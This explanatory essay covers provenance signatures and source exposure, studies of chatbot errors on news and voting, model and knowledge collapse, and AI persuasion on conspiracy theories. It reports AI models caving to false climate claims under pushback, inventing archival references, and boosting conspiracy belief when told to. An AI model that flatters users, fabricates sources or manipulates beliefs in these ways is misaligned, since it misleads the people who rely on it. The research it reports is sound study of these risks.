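A record that proves where a file came from can expose the person who made the file. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* describes several invented scenarios from a report by the human rights group WITNESS. In one, a documentary filmmaker gives her name when she installs her editing software. She later films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, unaware that the software has attached her name to the file.

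Leaving out the name may not be enough to hide the source. In another scenario, an organisation hides its identity in footage from a war zone, but the record still shows which editing tool it used. The same tool's signature appears on videos the organisation has published openly. Few groups in the region use the tool, so a hostile government can work out who filmed the footage. Viewers also face a risk, because some software contacts an outside server to check a record, and the server's owner can log who looked at what.

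WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* recommends safeguards rather than an end to signing. The C2PA standard already makes a creator's identity optional. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) describes ways to sign under a pseudonym or anonymously. For example, a photographer documenting abuses could show that she works for Reuters without revealing to anyone, including Reuters, which of its photographers had signed, so the agency could not give her name to a government that demanded it.

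That protects a photographer with an agency behind her, but someone who films a beating in a closed prison has no employer to name. In principle, a signature from the camera could help him more than anyone. It would be evidence that the recording is authentic even if viewers knew nothing about him, which would restore some of the credibility that an unknown person's video had before fakes became easy to make. He would need a phone that signs recordings without revealing its owner, and viewers would need to know that forgers couldn't imitate the signature, which Buchanan's image gives them reason to doubt.

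If he has no such phone, widespread signing would hurt him. Suppose a viewer is 50% sure that his video is genuine before she notices that it has no signature, and suppose forgers can never get one. If she goes by the signing rate for all genuine videos, her belief should fall to 49% when that rate is 5%, and to 5% when it is 95%. She could avoid misjudging his video by asking how often people in his position can sign. In a prison where guards confiscate phones and the only one left is ten years old, hardly any genuine video would have a signature, so its absence should barely change her mind.

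## Generative models as sources and as writers of the record

Signatures help people who look at recordings, but many people now ask a chatbot what happened instead of looking at a recording or reading a news report. One in five British adults uses AI tools such as ChatGPT to keep up with the news, according to the media regulator Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026). Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news, while overall trust in news fell to 37%, its lowest level since 2015. These figures don't show that the people who stopped trusting the media are the ones using chatbots, but someone who believes no newspaper might reasonably wonder whether a chatbot would serve her better.

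### How often chatbots get news and voting rules wrong

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is one of the largest tests of how chatbots handle news. Public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions such as whether Trump can run for a third term. Journalists rated more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them, according to the German broadcaster DW (2025).

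The EBU-BBC report found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI-generated answers. About 20% of answers had major errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated facts, and 31% had serious sourcing problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. Poor sourcing counted as a significant problem, so one news article's headline, *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, is too strong.

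The EBU and BBC report that, in a narrower comparison with the BBC's earlier study, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about eight months. The EBU was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026, and there seems to be no newer round, so the exact rates describe models that companies have since replaced. The judges also worked for broadcasters, which compete with chatbots for audiences.

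Voting rules are a better test of accuracy, because each question has an official answer. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a test of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections. The nonprofit that ran the test took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Its founder's summary, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), reports that in a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If every chatbot gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%.

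Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers with ones from the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. In a separate test, NPR reporters pressed five chatbots for voting advice until four listed candidates. OpenAI objected that most voters don't use ChatGPT like that, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

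Even these error rates don't make a chatbot worse than nothing. If the other 86% of answers were all useful, a voter with no other source would be better off believing the chatbots unless a misleading answer did about 15 times as much harm as a correct one did good. But voters can also check the election office's website, which takes hardly any longer to read and is much less likely to have the deadline wrong.

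Other tests in 2026 found higher error rates. In May, four chatbots made factual errors in nearly 36% of their answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The tests asked different questions and counted mistakes differently, so the results don't show whether chatbots improved between May and October. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods around sensitive subjects such as asylum. The chatbots did worse when a rule had recently changed or differed between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

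Chatbots did fairly well against propaganda in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. One was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot identified the false premise (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). A month later, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found chatbots still passing on material from Russian state outlets under European sanctions (Euronews, 2026, *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds*).

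Researchers backed by UNESCO and University College London asked 15 models climate questions and then disputed the correct answers. All 15 eventually agreed with false claims, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026). A distrustful user who argues with every source may therefore get her own opinion back from a chatbot and mistake it for independent confirmation.

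### Whether a chatbot frees its user from the media

A person who distrusts all media but trusts a chatbot still depends on the media for most news. In the voting study, local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of the chatbots' 1.6 million citations, and national outlets supplied 10.8%. The local and regional share rose to 31% when the questions repeated attacks on candidates. Much of the rest also comes from people whose work the user never sees. ChatGPT gets its American voting information from Democracy Works, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). The nonprofit's staff compile that information with state and local election officials.

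Someone who gets news from a chatbot adds a company to the chain of people he relies on, and he may lose sight of the others. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. If a chatbot had existed in September 2002, it would probably have repeated the *New York Times* story about Iraq's aluminium tubes, and he might not have noticed where the story came from.

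The best defence of a man who distrusts all media but relies on a chatbot is that the chatbot may weigh sources better than he could. If it compared forty reports and gave an anonymous website less weight than an inspector, his trust would be calibrated, and he would be better off than if he believed nothing, perhaps even better off than most newspaper readers. But this works only because some of the sources are good, and if he is right that none of them deserves belief, the chatbot's answers don't deserve it either.

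He can sometimes bypass the press by giving the model the original material. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that before a school board election, the psychologist David Rand uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked an AI to compare the candidates' views with his own. This works for events that somebody recorded and published in full, when there is reason to think the recording is genuine, but it wouldn't have helped anyone find out what had happened in a Kuwaiti hospital.

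### Model collapse

Chatbots also write a growing share of the text that later chatbots train on. Suppose a true but obscure fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and each new model trains on 1,000 documents that its predecessor wrote. If each model mentions the fact about as often as its training documents did, there is a 37% chance that none of the next 1,000 documents will include it, and then no later model can learn it. After ten generations, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 84%.

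Shumailov and colleagues called this process "model collapse" in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. Rare material disappeared first, and the output of later models drifted further from the original text. A prompt about medieval church towers eventually produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in every round, the damage was much smaller.

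Their main result assumes that each generation's output replaces the human text, but developers normally add new text to what they already have. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared the two cases in a simple statistical model. If synthetic data replace the old data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, each generation adds less error than the one before (1/4 of the first model's error, then 1/9, and so on), and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error. In a less optimistic analysis by Dohmatob and colleagues, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

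Total collapse is therefore unlikely as long as developers keep the older human text and select new material carefully. But older text can't help with last week's news, and a chatbot can pass on another model's mistake without retraining, by looking it up. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, describe a *Washington Post* test of more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist. Many of the errors came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-written.

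### Knowledge collapse

Even a perfectly accurate chatbot could reduce what a society knows, if people who get cheap answers stop finding things out for themselves. Andrew Peterson modelled this in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024). He assumed that knowledge follows a bell curve with long tails, that AI supplies only the middle of it, and that people judge whether rarer knowledge is worth the extra expense from its past returns. When AI answers were 20% cheaper than the alternative, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. The result depends on AI being confined to the middle and on people being slow to notice what they are missing.

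A 2026 working paper by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar drops the idea that AI favours common knowledge. Their AI can be excellent at answering individual questions. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, set out how its accuracy could still do harm:

1. Someone who works hard on a problem, such as a doctor with a puzzling patient, learns about that case and also adds a little to general knowledge.
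2. She bears the whole burden of the effort, while everyone shares the addition to general knowledge.
3. AI answers the question about the case but adds nothing to general knowledge.
4. As AI improves, she makes less effort, and general knowledge goes out of date faster than people replace it.
5. Answers about particular cases, including the AI's, become less useful, because people need general knowledge to interpret them and the AI draws on it too.

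In Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version, next year's stock of general knowledge is (1 − δ) times this year's, plus λ times people's effort, where δ is the share that goes out of date each year and λ is how much a unit of effort adds. Suppose δ is 10% and effort is just enough to keep the stock steady. If AI then halves people's effort, the stock falls to 80% of its old level after five years and eventually to 50%. The decline is slow enough that people may not notice it for years, because AI is giving them better answers. If less general knowledge also makes people's own effort less rewarding, they cut back again, and the stock can fall below a threshold and then keep falling to a much lower level.

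The model implies that more accurate AI can do harm beyond a certain point if people cut their own effort sharply in response. It does not prove that better AI always makes society worse off, as popular accounts claimed. Nobody has measured how sharply people cut their effort. The best evidence is from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. Activity there fell by about a quarter, compared with similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may have moved the same discussions to private places, and that people who save effort on one task may spend it on harder problems.

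They also criticise the assumption that AI can't add to general knowledge. As of late 2026, that assumption describes mathematics poorly but fits news much better, because somebody has to attend the council meeting, count the ballots or interview the doctors. If readers get a local paper's findings from a chatbot and stop paying for the paper, its reporters may lose their jobs, and the chatbot will have nothing to summarise. A public that avoids the media because it prefers AI could therefore destroy the reporting it still relies on.

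### AI-made pictures and documents of the past

In 2025, Facebook pages published AI-made portraits of supposed Auschwitz victims with moving life stories, some about people who had never existed. Forgers altered the historical record long before AI, usually for political reasons, but many of the people who ran such pages wanted the money that popular posts earn. The Auschwitz-Birkenau museum, which keeps the camp's archive and publishes photographs of real victims, warned the public about the pages and called the invented portraits disrespectful to the dead. In January 2026, German memorials and other institutions that document the Holocaust published an open letter asking platforms to act against such content without waiting for complaints and to stop paying its creators.

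A reader who believes one of these posts may learn nothing false about the Holocaust as a whole. The damage comes later, when a Holocaust denier can point to a page of victims and truthfully say that it is fabricated. Archivists can answer the denier as David King answered Stalin's retouchers, with original prints and records of where they came from. A photograph that an archive catalogued before 2020 can't have come from today's image generators, though it may have been forged by older methods.

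Chatbots also invent documents. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned researchers that chatbots make up references to records its archives don't hold. The Library of Virginia has had the same problem, and its staff find it hard to prove to a reader that a unique manuscript never existed. A reader who already distrusts institutions may conclude that the library is hiding the manuscript.

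### Dialogues with AI that weaken conspiracy theories

The most hopeful evidence concerns people many researchers had thought almost impossible to persuade. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, about either that theory or an unrelated topic. Among those who discussed the theory, belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. About a quarter of them no longer thought the theory was likely to be true.

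Belief in conspiracies that really happened didn't fall, so the conversations didn't simply make people doubt more. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The model therefore improved discernment, which the warnings about AI fakes had failed to do. Unlike a general warning, it could respond to the particular evidence each person gave.

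Follow-up experiments by the same group and others found that the dialogues work about as well when people think they are talking to a human expert, and that most of the effect disappears if the model is not allowed to use facts and evidence. Rand told the Inquirer that models persuade because they offer "facts or factual claims" and explain them clearly. However, a factual claim can persuade people even if it is false. In a British study of nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

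In a 2026 preprint, Costello and other colleagues tested the danger by telling GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief in the theory about as effectively as it lowered it, and the ordinary version did nearly as well. A corrective conversation afterwards reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the theory. Whether such dialogues help the public therefore depends on who writes the instructions, which users normally can't see.

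AI-assisted fact-checking has a more mixed record. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people headlines with verdicts from ChatGPT, which identified 90% of the false headlines but was unsure about most of the true ones. Its verdicts didn't improve people's discernment on average, whereas human fact-checks did. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. That model is long out of date, and newer ones that search the web should recognise far more true headlines, but in 2026 Grok still made the same kind of mistake about Netanyahu's genuine video. Fact-checkers' own use of AI is less risky because a person can decide whether the claims the software picks out are false.

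### A few models as a shared source

People who don't trust any of the same newspapers may still use the same few chatbots. If supporters of rival parties asked about an election count and got the same accurate answer, they would share a source. But the answer wouldn't be common knowledge, because each person would get it in private and couldn't tell what the other side had read. The answers may also differ, since models change their answers to agree with users who argue. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) fears that such systems could give each person a version of the world that fits their existing beliefs. A model that answered publicly, and gave everyone the same answer to the same question, would be more useful for settling disputes.

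It would also make errors more dangerous. Suppose voters rely on 100 equally popular local sources for a registration deadline, and each source independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. Nearly always, between 4% and 16% of voters get the wrong date. If they all rely on one model with the same 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 90% chance that nobody is misled and a 10% chance that everybody is. The average number of misled voters is the same, but in the second case nobody hears a different date from a neighbour and decides to check.

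Using several companies' models helps only if their errors differ, and the models that Tan and colleagues tested often missed the same fakes. Chatbots may have learned from the same text or found the same bad website, so agreement between them can be much weaker evidence than it looks.

A shared bias would be harder to notice than a wrong date. If two newspapers each reach half the voters and shift their vote two points in opposite directions, the effects cancel out. A model that shifts the vote of the whole electorate two points towards one candidate changes the gap between the candidates by four points, enough to decide many elections. That influence also makes a widely used model a valuable target. NPR reports that campaigns and influence operations already write material hoping chatbots will repeat it.

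On the other hand, a company can correct a widely used model for everyone within hours, which nobody can do with a rumour. Outsiders can also ask the model thousands of questions and publish its mistakes, as the voting researchers did. They found the wrong deadlines by comparing the answers with the official rules, so such checks work only while someone keeps a reliable record outside the model.
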